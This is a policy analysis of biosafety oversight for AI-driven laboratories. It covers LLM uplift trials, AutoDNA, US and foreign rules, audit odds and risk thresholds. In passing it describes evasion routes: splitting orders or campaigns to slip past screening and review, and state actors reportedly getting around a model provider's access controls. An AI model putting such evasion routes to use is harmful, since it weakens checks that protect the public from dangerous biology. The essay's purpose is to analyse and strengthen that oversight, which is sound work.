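Opponents of new rules also have reason to fear an accident, because it could lead to more bureaucracy. In 1996, Nicole Wan died after researchers at the University of Rochester accidentally gave her a lethal dose of an anaesthetic. Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial drew wide attention in 1999. Between 1998 and 2002, the government suspended or restricted federally funded research at eight major hospitals and universities, including Duke and Johns Hopkins. According to the Institute for Progress, universities responded by hiring compliance staff and documenting everything, which produced much of the bureaucracy that researchers now complain about.

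A laboratory accident involving AI could bring a harsher reaction. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a Senate bill from February 2025 that would ban federal research grants to any institution that conducts certain gain-of-function research. A bill like that would be more likely to pass after an outbreak.

More paperwork beforehand might not have saved either patient. A committee that reviews a protocol can't see a doctor give the wrong dose. Gelsinger's death is a better argument for independent reviewers than for more reviewers. The lead investigator had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, the university depended on that company for research funding, and the oversight bodies consisted largely of the university's own staff.

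Whether a new rule is worth having as insurance depends on how many laboratories it slows down. A rule might, for example, take two weeks a year from each of 1,000 self-driving laboratories. If its only benefit were to help avoid an accident that closed them all for a year, it would have to cut the annual chance of such a shutdown by almost 4 percentage points to save more research time than it used. If almost all the risk came from 50 of the laboratories and the rule applied only to those, a cut of 0.2 points would be enough.

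## Do AI-driven experiments create hazards that present rules miss?

The case for new approval rules often combines two claims. One is that AI makes experiments more dangerous, by helping people do hazardous work they couldn't do before or by running equipment unattended. The other is that existing rules don't cover the dangerous work. If AI adds to a hazard that committees already review, they may need more staff and better questions but no new powers. A gap that leaves dangerous work unreviewed is worth closing even if AI has nothing to do with it.

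So far, the evidence that present rules have gaps is much stronger than the evidence that AI-driven experiments create a new hazard. But the best experiment on the hazard used AI models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI helps untrained people do difficult biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a biosafety level 2 laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Their five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus.

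The team randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main measure) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
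| Grew human cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference on the main measure. It seems to have helped most with growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, but the gap was statistically significant only among the regular attenders. The AI group got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

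The main result is weak evidence that AI was useless, because only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a modest benefit or even a small handicap, but it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely.

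More than half of the people without AI managed to keep human cells alive, a skill the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to stop people from misusing biology, since some misuse would need only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing result gives this argument some support, and it has little to do with AI.

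### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A reanalysis of the trial suggests that participants were held back partly by the models, which often gave them bad advice, as well as by a lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) compared the AI group's chat transcripts with their notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. The original records suggested that 56 people had chosen the right materials and that 12 of them, or 21 percent, had succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, which makes the success rate 12 out of 29, or 41 percent.

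Choosing the materials required no laboratory skill, so a better model could have helped many of those who chose wrongly. It might not have helped them finish, because the 29 who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly worded questions better. They think a new trial with more advanced models could find a larger benefit. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that did the reanalysis with RAND, also published the essay by Jia and colleagues, so the reanalysis and the essay are not independent opinions.

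Most of the other evidence concerns planning. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers models released up to October 2025. It found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* calls this "almost five times more likely", which overstates the effect because it treats odds as probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 percent of the AI group succeeded, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate. Transformer also quotes the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, but the quoted finding doesn't include how many would have succeeded without it.

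*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes another 2026 study, in which 57 novices answered biosecurity questions on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The results may differ from the laboratory trial's as much because of the kind of task as because of the models.

In November, the AI company Reflection published a small planning trial of its own model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the model with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and concludes that neither gives novices material help with a biological weapon. It cites the small sample and one extreme result, but these make the trial inconclusive and don't show that the help is immaterial. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials with stronger models, which should be more informative.

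AI's ability to run laboratory robots could matter more than its ability to give better advice. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), code written by a language model ran a robot through a routine DNA assembly, and all three attempts succeeded. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, reports that AI agents beat the median expert at laboratory automation tasks. Someone still has to own, stock and maintain the robot, and *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), published in May by the security organisation NTI, describes physical work as a significant constraint on AI in biology.

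Trained people may be a greater concern than novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern have serious research programmes and routinely get around its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat. Trials with novices and conditions on US grants would reveal little about such programmes.

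### What AutoDNA did

The Shanghai laboratory AutoDNA shows how much of an experiment AI agents can now run. Its developers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described it in Nature on November 4, 2026. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) describes separate agents that search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol, write the code, run the equipment, analyse the results and revise the plan. Each instrument has a plain-language description and a standard way to call it, so the agents can combine instruments without an expert fixing the whole procedure beforehand. In one demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and recover it correctly.

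People did more than that number suggests. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that they built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, interpreted some results and stepped in after a few equipment failures. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. The developers did not test whether a novice could use AutoDNA for dangerous work, or how much it would help.

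Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist whom Turner quotes, worries that people cannot keep track of an experiment once they have started it in AutoDNA, and thinks a person should stay involved throughout. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, conceded much of this, replying that the laboratory would need its own biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that a person must authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

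AutoDNA simulates the code for its instruments before running it. Turner notes that this could catch an attempt to measure a sample before anyone has loaded it, but not an experiment with a harmful purpose. He wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments, control who has access and record who authorised the work. He also wants tests of what people can do with the complete system, because testing the language model alone would miss what the robots add.

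The person who requests an experiment from such a laboratory may know very little biology, because the equipment, the software and the staff who maintain them supply the expertise. It therefore makes sense to give the laboratory's operator, as well as the requester, a duty to check.

### Few accident records

There are too few good accident records to show whether Lucks is right to worry. Beyond the incidents that *Safe-SDL* lists, the available accounts come mostly from developers, who decide what to report. The accounts of GPT-5's two faulty plates and AutoDNA's equipment failures mention no injuries. Both projects were low-risk, so we can infer little from them about what a similar fault would do in a laboratory that handles pathogens. The registry of accidents and near misses that GovAI wants would help, provided it also counted uneventful runs.

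The causes of accidents matter as much as their number. A jammed rack or a collision could happen in any automated laboratory, whoever designed the experiment. AI adds the possibility that working equipment will carry out a bad instruction that no person wrote. In one harmless example, GPT-5 specified a negative volume of water. According to Scientific American, technicians noticed the mistake and ran the plate anyway, so having people present did not stop the run. They might have been more careful with a toxic material, but it would be unwise to assume so.

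AI might also notice problems that tired staff miss. To do so, it would have to recognise a failed experiment from messy data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* tests this skill, among others, with 100 routine tasks. OpenAI reports that its newer model has improved but that models still fall short.

### Where the US rules stop

The main US rules on hazardous biology are tied to federal funding, so the same experiment can face very different requirements depending on who pays for it.

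| Who does the work | Gain-of-function policy, July 2026 | DNA screening policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University team with a federal life sciences grant | Attestation before funding, and federal review of potential DGOF research | Must buy from certified suppliers |
| The same university, using a private gift | University must look for restricted work and report it once a year | Probably the same duty, because the university receives federal money |
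| Company with no federal life sciences money | Encouraged to follow similar procedures | Not covered |
| Customer of a cloud laboratory | Depends on who funds the customer and the laboratory | Depends on who funds the customer and the laboratory |

The July policy applies to some privately funded research. A university with federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research, including projects funded from other sources, against the definitions of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) and potential DGOF research. Each year it must report any such research it finds to the agency that provides most of its federal life sciences funding. The agency includes this information in its own annual report to the White House and treats it as confidential business information where appropriate.

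This rule requires a yearly report but not permission. The U.S. Government policy "strongly" encourages institutions to have procedures for stopping dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, but it bars only federal funding of that research. According to a footnote, stopping the research nationwide would take new legislation. Yearly reporting is also slow for automated work. A donor-funded, three-week campaign of experiments could end 11 months before any federal official heard about it.

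Some rules do apply to private laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program controls listed pathogens and toxins regardless of who funds the work, although a newly designed agent may not be on the list. Cities such as Boston also require permits. For chemistry, federal workplace law requires employers to write a safety plan naming the operations that need the employer's prior approval. The plan protects staff, but it leaves employers to approve their own experiments.

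### Customers and split orders

The July policy's definitions cover some cloud laboratories, although the policy never mentions them. A "research institution" can be a company, and "life sciences research" includes federal funding to build research capacity. The biology laboratories in the National Science Foundation's new network would therefore probably have to check their customers' experiments as well as their own, while a commercial laboratory with no federal life sciences money would not have to.

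Even where the policy applies, it fits single paid runs poorly because it was clearly written for grants. It gives the first decision to a principal investigator, and a customer who pays for a single run may not have one. The laboratory could make its own assessment, but only if the customer explains what the experiment is for.

The ban on work with "entities of concern" covers research conducted in a country of concern, or conducted outside the United States by a listed person or institution. If a listed person in another country sends instructions to a robot in Boston, it is unclear where the research takes place, and therefore whether the ban applies. Agencies could settle this with a sentence of guidance. Export controls may also apply, though SIPRI has warned that cloud laboratories make them harder to enforce.

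A customer can also divide a project among several companies, perhaps in different countries. Each would see only one part, which might look harmless, and none would be responsible for the whole, so careful vetting by each company is not enough. Legitimate customers routinely divide projects to save money or protect trade secrets, so the practice is not suspicious in itself. For the riskiest categories of work, the companies would need some way to compare orders without revealing their customers' secrets to one another.

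### Screening synthetic DNA

Most purely computational work is exempt from the July policy's ban, so the DNA order is an important point for stopping a dangerous design from being made. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new policy on screening these orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

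To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, check orders with screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the screening by trying to get dangerous orders past it. Under the 2024 rules, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the laboratory. They must run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is particularly important for self-driving laboratories, because one that makes its own DNA may never place an order that an outside supplier could screen. AutoDNA's demonstrations included making DNA.

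Again, not everyone has to comply. Private companies and individuals may buy from any supplier, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but they don't have to. NTI supports combining two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that would cover every supplier in the US market. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation of that kind, which makes sense because they now compete with firms that don't screen.

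A law would still not prevent split orders if each screener checked only its own orders. Under the new policy, screeners report flagged orders to federal authorities, who could connect two suspicious orders from the same customer but would not connect orders that nobody had flagged. The eight years of records could help investigators afterwards.

### What the audit ceiling means

For federal grants, the July policy relies heavily on investigators to recognise restricted work. The federal review panel can randomly audit investigators' attestations that their work is not restricted, but no more than 25 percent of them a year.

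At the ceiling, a false attestation has a one-in-four chance of an audit that year. The auditors must then recognise that it is false. If they did so half the time, the chances of detection would be:

| Share audited | One false attestation | At least one of five false attestations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 49% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 12% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

These odds may be high enough to deter lying. If a five-year ban would cost a university $1 billion, a 2.5 percent chance of that ban is an expected loss of $25 million. Scientists who lie may also fear their colleagues more than auditors.

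Deterrence does not prevent honest mistakes, which are more likely in AI-driven work. An investigator may sincerely attest that a campaign is safe before the software has chosen most of the experiments. An auditor who reads the same proposal will not know what the software will choose either. To catch such mistakes, the panel would have to examine what the robots did.

Random audits are also an inefficient way to find rare false attestations. If 10 of 10,000 negative attestations were false, the panel would have to audit 2,500 to expect to include two or three of them, and it might recognise only one. Each agency could do better by first checking proposals that combine pathogens with software that chooses its own experiments. A random sample could still help show how many cases the agencies' own checks miss. Neither method would cover private work, for which nobody signs an attestation.

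### Rules that apply whoever pays

Great Britain regulates laboratories rather than grants. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, anyone planning to work with genetically modified organisms in a laboratory must assess the risk and get a safety committee's advice on the assessment. They must also notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before first using a site for this work. Work in the two highest of four risk classes needs official consent before it starts. Separate rules cover unmodified pathogens.

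These duties would apply to a start-up's robots as much as to a university's. A cloud laboratory would have to meet them even if its customer was privately funded or lived abroad. The British system therefore avoids the largest gap in the American one, at least for genetic modification. The problem of self-assessment remains, because the laboratory makes the first judgement about its own risk class. A campaign that changes as it runs would also be as hard to classify in Britain as in the United States.

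Britain has been less strict about DNA orders. The government's 2024 screening guidance was voluntary, whereas the new US policy will bind federal grantees. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for using AI to defend against biological threats. The money will pay for research, but the announcement does not create an approval rule.

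China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, also ties approval to risk instead of funding. It requires organisations to get approval for, or register, biotechnology research that the government classes as high or medium risk. China, home to AutoDNA, therefore has a legal route for reviewing a private project that US policy would only encourage its sponsor to review. This comparison doesn't cover how well officials enforce any of these laws.

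### A new hazard or more of the old one?

If AI doubles the number of experiments and the accident rate stays the same, the number of accidents will also double. That is a good reason to hire more safety staff, but the existing rules may still cover the right things. New rules are better justified if AI lets different people do dangerous work, produces agents that reviewers can't assess, or causes kinds of accidents that people working without it don't.

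GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents both widen the range of people who could misuse biological design tools and let experts test far more designs. Suppose one design in a million is unexpectedly dangerous. A scientist who tests 10 designs has about one chance in 100,000 of making a dangerous one, while software that tests 10,000 has about one chance in 100. The risk per test is the same, but a committee that could reasonably ignore the total risk in the first project should not ignore it in the second.

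Several kinds of evidence would help to show whether the hazard is new.

The most direct test would be another laboratory trial with current models. It should include people with some training, who can spot bad advice and ask better questions, and a group with access to an automated laboratory. The tasks could again use harmless stand-ins. A trial the size of Active Site's would almost certainly detect a fivefold increase in the 6.6 percent success rate. Reliably detecting a 1.4-fold increase would require about 1,500 people in each group, so another small trial with no significant result could not rule out an increase of that size.

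In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold improvement with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts call for some caution, because they overestimated how many participants would succeed in the first trial. They expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but the actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent.

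Researchers could compare accidents in AI-driven and human-designed experiments that use the same equipment and similar materials. If the accident rate per run and the causes were the same, AI would have added little beyond more experiments. A cluster of accidents in AI-driven experiments where the equipment worked properly but the instructions were dangerous would be evidence of a new kind of hazard.

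A government could test whether present rules catch these hazards by having testers send cloud laboratories harmless requests that resemble work the laboratories should refuse or question, much as NIST plans to test DNA screeners. Some requests would be privately funded, and some would be split among several companies. The share accepted without question would directly measure how often the rules fail to catch such work.

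## Where should the thresholds for hazard and cost be set?

Rules that require stricter review of dangerous or expensive experiments need a review threshold, the level of hazard or cost above which that review applies. If the threshold is too low, reviewers spend their time on routine work such as preparing salt solutions. If it is too high or too vague to apply, dangerous experiments go ahead without the stricter review.

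### Lists and likely consequences

A rule can mark hazardous work by listing agents and experiments, or by asking someone to judge what the work might lead to.

Lists are easy to use. A scientist can check one in a minute, and an auditor will usually reach the same answer. Engineers can also program a self-driving laboratory to block any recipe that contains a listed toxin, but programming it to recognise a threat to society would be much harder.

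Lists also go out of date quickly. In early 2019, no list could have included the virus that causes Covid-19, which was then unknown. An AI system that designs proteins or viruses may produce ones that have no name. And lists can cover too much, since a weakened vaccine strain may share its name with a deadly microbe. The federal select agent rules handle this with a second list, of excluded strains, which officials also have to keep up to date.

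A test based on likely consequences covers a new agent immediately, but reasonable people can disagree about how it applies to the same experiment.

The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research combines a list with a test of risk, although the government calls it a shift from a list-based approach to a "risk-based approach". The policy doesn't list agents, but it lists seven experimental outcomes, and work counts as DGOF only if it involves one of them and could also seriously harm society. One of the seven is recreating an extinct agent. Huxiu gives the example of the 1918 flu virus, and notes that a team led by an NIH scientist completed research of this kind in 2012. The policy also names mirror organisms, which nobody has made, so a list can cover a future danger if someone thinks of it in time. NIH's draft biosafety policy also combines a test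 of risk with a short list, in this case of materials.

Requiring both conditions lets an investigator who believes that serious harm is impossible leave out work with a listed outcome. It also excludes work that could do serious harm without any of the seven outcomes, such as growing a large volume of an unmodified virus, though the select agent rules cover some of this work. It would be safer to review work that meets either condition. Listed work would then get at least a brief check without any argument about probabilities, and the list would not have to be complete, because reviewers would judge everything else by its likely consequences. However, they would also have to review more harmless work.

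### What the policy leaves open

Work counts as potential DGOF research only if specialists expect one of the seven outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy doesn't put a number on this. If one university's committee reads "non-trivial" as at least 1 in 100 and another's reads it as at least 1 in 10,000, only the second university would send the federal panel an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a virus spread more easily.

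The definition of "significant negative societal consequences" is equally open. It covers events that substantially harm public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Smaller effects, for example on farming, tourism and health care, can count together. The effects can also include an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that someone could use to do harm, so an experiment might qualify even if no dangerous material leaves the laboratory. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, so a crop disease that cost farmers $100 million in exports might or might not qualify.

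Marc Lipsitch, whom SEJ quotes warning that the policy could prove too loose or too strict, is not opposed to strict rules. In 2024, he gave the previous policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller that it was "a lot clearer and more specific" in many ways than the guidance before it. In May 2025, he cautiously supported the executive order that led to the present policy, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He now complains mainly that nobody can tell how strict the policy will be. He and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worry that this uncertainty will hold back research that carries almost no risk of causing disease, Huxiu reports.

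The policy could also be too strict for some projects and too loose for others. A cautious university might send the panel harmless work on antibodies, while an ambitious one decides that its riskiest experiment is "highly unlikely" to produce anything dangerous and doesn't refer it. The number of referrals could look about right even though the panel was reviewing the wrong projects.

### When a review is worth its cost

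Some arithmetic shows why a single standard of likelihood doesn't work. Suppose a review costs $20,000, including the scientists' time, and halves the chance of a serious accident. It is worth doing when:

½ × chance of an accident × loss from the accident > $20,000

If an accident would cost $100 million, the review is worth its cost when the chance of the accident is above 1 in 2,500. For a $10 billion accident, that threshold falls to 1 in 250,000.

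| Loss from an accident | Review pays if the chance of an accident is above |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 25 |
| $100 million | 1 in 2,500 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 250,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 25 million |

The inputs are invented, and a less effective or slower review would be justified only if an accident were more likely. If the review removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold for a $10 billion accident would rise to 1 in 50,000. If the review still halved the risk but also caused a delay that cost $200,000, the threshold would be about 1 in 23,000. Both probabilities are still far below what most people would call likely.

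A test of "non-trivial likelihood" could therefore miss the $10 billion case, because most experts would call a 1 in 250,000 chance highly unlikely, and the policy excludes highly unlikely outcomes however bad they are.

Whether the policy misses such cases depends on which event has to be likely. Suppose an experiment has one chance in 20 of making a virus spread more easily and, if that happens, one chance in 12,500 of an escape that costs $10 billion. The overall chance of disaster is 1 in 250,000. A committee that asks how likely the virus is to change will refer the experiment, but one that asks how likely the disaster is probably won't. The policy defines likelihood for an "outcome" but uses only the word "could" for the harm to society, which suggests that the committee should ask about the change in the virus.

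The first question is better, but it also has a gap. Another experiment might have a one in 5,000 chance of changing the virus and, if it did, a one in 50 chance of causing a disaster. Its overall risk would be the same as the first experiment's, yet a committee could exclude it under either interpretation.

Federal agencies could close much of this gap in their guidance by telling committees to require less likelihood of harm before starting a review when the possible harm is greater. Nobody can reliably tell a 1-in-250,000 risk from a 1-in-25,000 one, so precise numbers would give a false sense of accuracy. But committees can distinguish an agent that might make one technician ill from one that could spread through a city. For an agent that could spread through a city, any plausible route to one of the seven outcomes should be enough to start a review.

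### Why a campaign needs its own threshold

Small risks add up when robots run thousands of experiments. The GPT-5 protein project tested about 36,000 mixtures. They were nothing like this dangerous, but suppose that each run in a campaign of that size had an independent 1-in-250,000 chance of a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident would be:

1 − (1 − 1/250,000)^36,000 ≈ 13%

If an accident would cost $10 billion, the expected loss from the campaign would be about $1.4 billion. But each run alone is barely risky enough to justify a $20,000 review, and a committee that considered the runs separately could reasonably allow them all.

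The 13 percent figure depends on the runs being independent. If the danger came from one shared fault, such as a badly sealed cabinet, accidents would cluster and the chance of at least one would be lower. In the extreme case where every run has an accident or none does, that chance would be only 1 in 250,000. The expected number of accidents would be the same, though, so the campaign would still deserve a review.

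The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which may be too optimistic for an AI-driven campaign. Software that searches for the most stable version of a virus moves closer to one of the seven listed outcomes with each successful round. The last hundred runs could be much more dangerous than the first hundred, and a reviewer who looked only at the early runs would not see the increase.

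To keep the risk of the whole campaign at 1 in 250,000, the average run would need a risk of about 1 in 9 billion, which nobody can measure. A campaign threshold therefore has to rely on things people can count or check, such as the number of untested variants, the total volume of material, and whether the software can change a genetic sequence. For example, a university might require full committee review for any campaign that will make more than 100 new variants of a disease-causing microbe. The number would be arbitrary at first, but the university could adjust it after seeing how many campaigns exceeded it and what reviewers found.

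A team could avoid such a rule by dividing its work. Three campaigns of 12,000 runs would each have a 4.7 percent chance of an accident, but their combined risk would still be 13 percent. So the threshold should also apply to a laboratory's yearly total for similar material.

The July policy partly addresses accumulated risk by requiring investigators to assess a whole project and keep reassessing it, but it provides no method for adding up the risk of many runs. The agencies' guidance could provide one, ideally with an automated campaign as a worked example.

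### Which cost thresholds are in force

Cost thresholds protect money and machine time that other researchers could use. Several of the US figures changed between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH: contact the institute before applying for a large grant | $500,000 in direct costs in any year | Abolished on December 3, 2025 |
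| NIH: approval to add a US partner institution to a grant | A new subaward, with no cost threshold | In force since June 1, 2026 |
| Department of Energy: staged approval of buildings and major equipment | Total cost above $50 million | Revised order in force since August 5, 2026 |
| Same order: approval by an under secretary | $300 million to just under $1 billion | In force |
| Same order: approval by the deputy secretary | $1 billion or more | In force |

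Under NIH's $500,000 rule, an applicant with an expensive proposal had to contact the institute that would fund it before applying, and include a letter confirming that the institute had agreed to accept the application. NIH's *Updated Application Policies* (2025) removed both requirements with immediate effect.

The newer NIH rule depends on who does the work. Boston University's *NIH Prior Approval Requirement for Changes to Domestic Subawards* explains that grant holders now need permission to add a domestic subaward that was not in the approved application. A team that needed another university's robots halfway through a campaign might have to get NIH's permission even if the work cost little. The team could probably spend much more at a commercial cloud laboratory without needing permission under this rule, because federal grant rules usually treat routine services as purchases rather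 than subawards.

NIH is also short of reviewers' attention. Its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 funding round, before small-business applications had arrived. Most panels will discuss only 30 to 35 percent of their applications, instead of the usual half. Three reviewers will still write critiques of each one, but applications in the middle third can be funded without panel discussion. The critiques may catch a weak design, but it would be unwise to rely on them to notice that software might choose a dangerous experiment in a project's second year.

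The Department of Energy releases money for large projects in stages. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026) sets out five decisions:

1. Does the department need the project?
2. Which option is best, and roughly what will it cost?
3. What are the final scope, schedule and budget?
4. Is the project ready for construction?
5. Is it ready to operate?

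If the top of the cost range grows by more than 50 percent between the second and third decisions, officials have to reconsider the chosen option. The order also states that a project's owner should never be the only person to estimate its cost, because the owner has a conflict of interest.

Most self-driving laboratories are too small for the full process. The 20 teams in the National Science Foundation's network will receive an average of $19 million each, well under the $50 million threshold, and the order also excludes grants. For projects under $300 million, the Department of Energy can delegate authority to the contractor that runs the national laboratory. This fits a wider effort to reduce paperwork, with about 58 directives revised or cancelled, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026).

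The order also doesn't cover the experiments themselves. The last decision it requires is whether the facility can start operating, so reviewers would check that a robotic laboratory worked and had come in on budget, but not what the robots did afterwards.

Funders could commit money to a costly campaign in stages. With a $1 million budget, for example, they might release $100,000 first and the rest only if the AI system had done better than a standard search method. Someone other than the campaign's leader should estimate the cost of the remaining runs, particularly if the AI system drafted the budget.

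### How shared facilities ration time

Review panels at large shared instruments allocate instrument time rather than money. The Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee fires neutrons at materials to reveal their structure. One of its instruments usually gets 30 to 50 general proposals per round and has received as many as 90. After review by outside experts, 20 to 65 percent are accepted, according to *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025).

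That study also tested whether language models could help rank proposals by comparing them in pairs. It checked the models' rankings against the reviewers' past scores and against which projects led to publications. Those are reasonable measures of scientific promise, but neither would show whether a model had ranked a hazardous experiment first.

Beamline facilities, which direct intense X-rays at samples, review hazards separately from the science. At the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, each scheduled experiment needs a safety form that lists the people, what they will do and the hazards, according to *Experiment Safety Overview*. In a guide, the facility tells users not to paste in their proposal, because the science "has already been approved" and the form is for safety. At the Advanced Light Source, a similar facility in Berkeley, users can add people to an experiment after approval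 but not new materials or equipment, according to *Using the ESAF Application*.

Scientific review and safety review have to be separate so that a facility can waive one without waiving the other. *Generic Rolling Access to Synchrotron Radiation Facilities* (2025) proposes that X-ray facilities schedule academic projects continuously, in order of their ratings. Commercial projects would go straight to the top of the queue because they skip external scientific review. That is defensible if the customer pays the full cost and the facility limits how much time it sells, but the customer must still complete the safety form.

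### When software chooses after the panel has decided

Allocation panels judge a proposal once, but the software may make most of its choices later. The National Synchrotron Light Source II, an X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, has already dealt with a simple version of this problem. *A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (Corrao, Maffettone and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents were used to map thin films of aluminium, nickel and platinum on two beamlines there.

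The agents save beamline time. Measuring every point on a film 60 millimetres across would take about two days on the faster beamline, at 10 seconds a point, and about four months on the slower one, at 10 minutes a point. Researchers usually get a few days, and in three days the slower beamline could measure about 430 of roughly 17,000 points, or 2.5 percent. The agents group the existing results, predict which unmeasured points would be most informative, and request those next. In a simulation with a different material, this worked better than a regular grid or random sampling, though the simulation can't show how much time it would save in live experiments.

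People control which requests reach the instrument. An agent sends each request to an "adjudicator", a program that researchers control. They can also use it to add their own measurements or change the agent's role. The adjudicator passes permitted requests to a queue that accepts only measurements people have defined. The agents can't interact with the safety interlocks, which must be in the right state before a measurement can run.

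The original decisions about merit and safety still hold in this case, because the agent can only choose where to point an approved beam at an approved sample. A bad choice wastes 10 minutes. Other choices would undermine one decision or the other, and facilities could sort them roughly like this:

| What the software wants to do | Back to the allocation panel? | Back to safety staff? |
|---|---|---|
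| Measure different points on an approved sample | No | No |
| Heat the sample above the approved temperature | No | Yes |
| Add a new chemical that serves the same question | No | Yes |
| Use the remaining time for a different question | Yes | Only if the hazards change |
| Continue for two more days | Yes | Only if the added runs raise the total risk |

A telescope allocation panel doesn't have to meet again each time selection software picks a target. Panels have long approved "target of opportunity" programmes, which give astronomers time to observe an event that has not happened yet, such as a nearby supernova, and let them claim that time when one appears. The panel approves the rule for choosing a target without knowing what the target will be. It could treat selection software in the same way, by asking what the software is designed to maximise, which targets it may choose, and when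 it must stop and return the remaining hours.

Public programmes are funding more of these systems before such questions have become routine. Much of the US effort now comes under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers, AI models, data and automated laboratories. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that AI-driven autonomous laboratories are one of its 26 national challenges, and that the department has issued a call for robotic test sites that other laboratories and companies could share. They propose that an AI system's autonomy should match the "cost, risk, and reversibility" of each action. This is a good principle for an allocation panel, but their roadmap lists human override, screening and audit as research priorities rather than conditions of funding.

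The laboratories are at different stages. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) is linking its instruments and computers through its INTERSECT project while its researchers develop safeguards for data, cybersecurity and responsible use of AI. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in Washington state, has installed a robotic platform for growing microbes at a shared facility. Its scientists are working towards having AI rank the samples and robots run the next logical experiment, according to PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026). PNNL paid for a separate robotics space, the Autonomy Studio, with research funds it controls, so the decision to build it was largely internal.

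PNNL wants every experiment to include some autonomy within five years. If it gets close to that goal, whether AI chooses the experiments will be a useless review threshold, because the answer will nearly always be yes. Reviewers would do better to ask what the software can choose.

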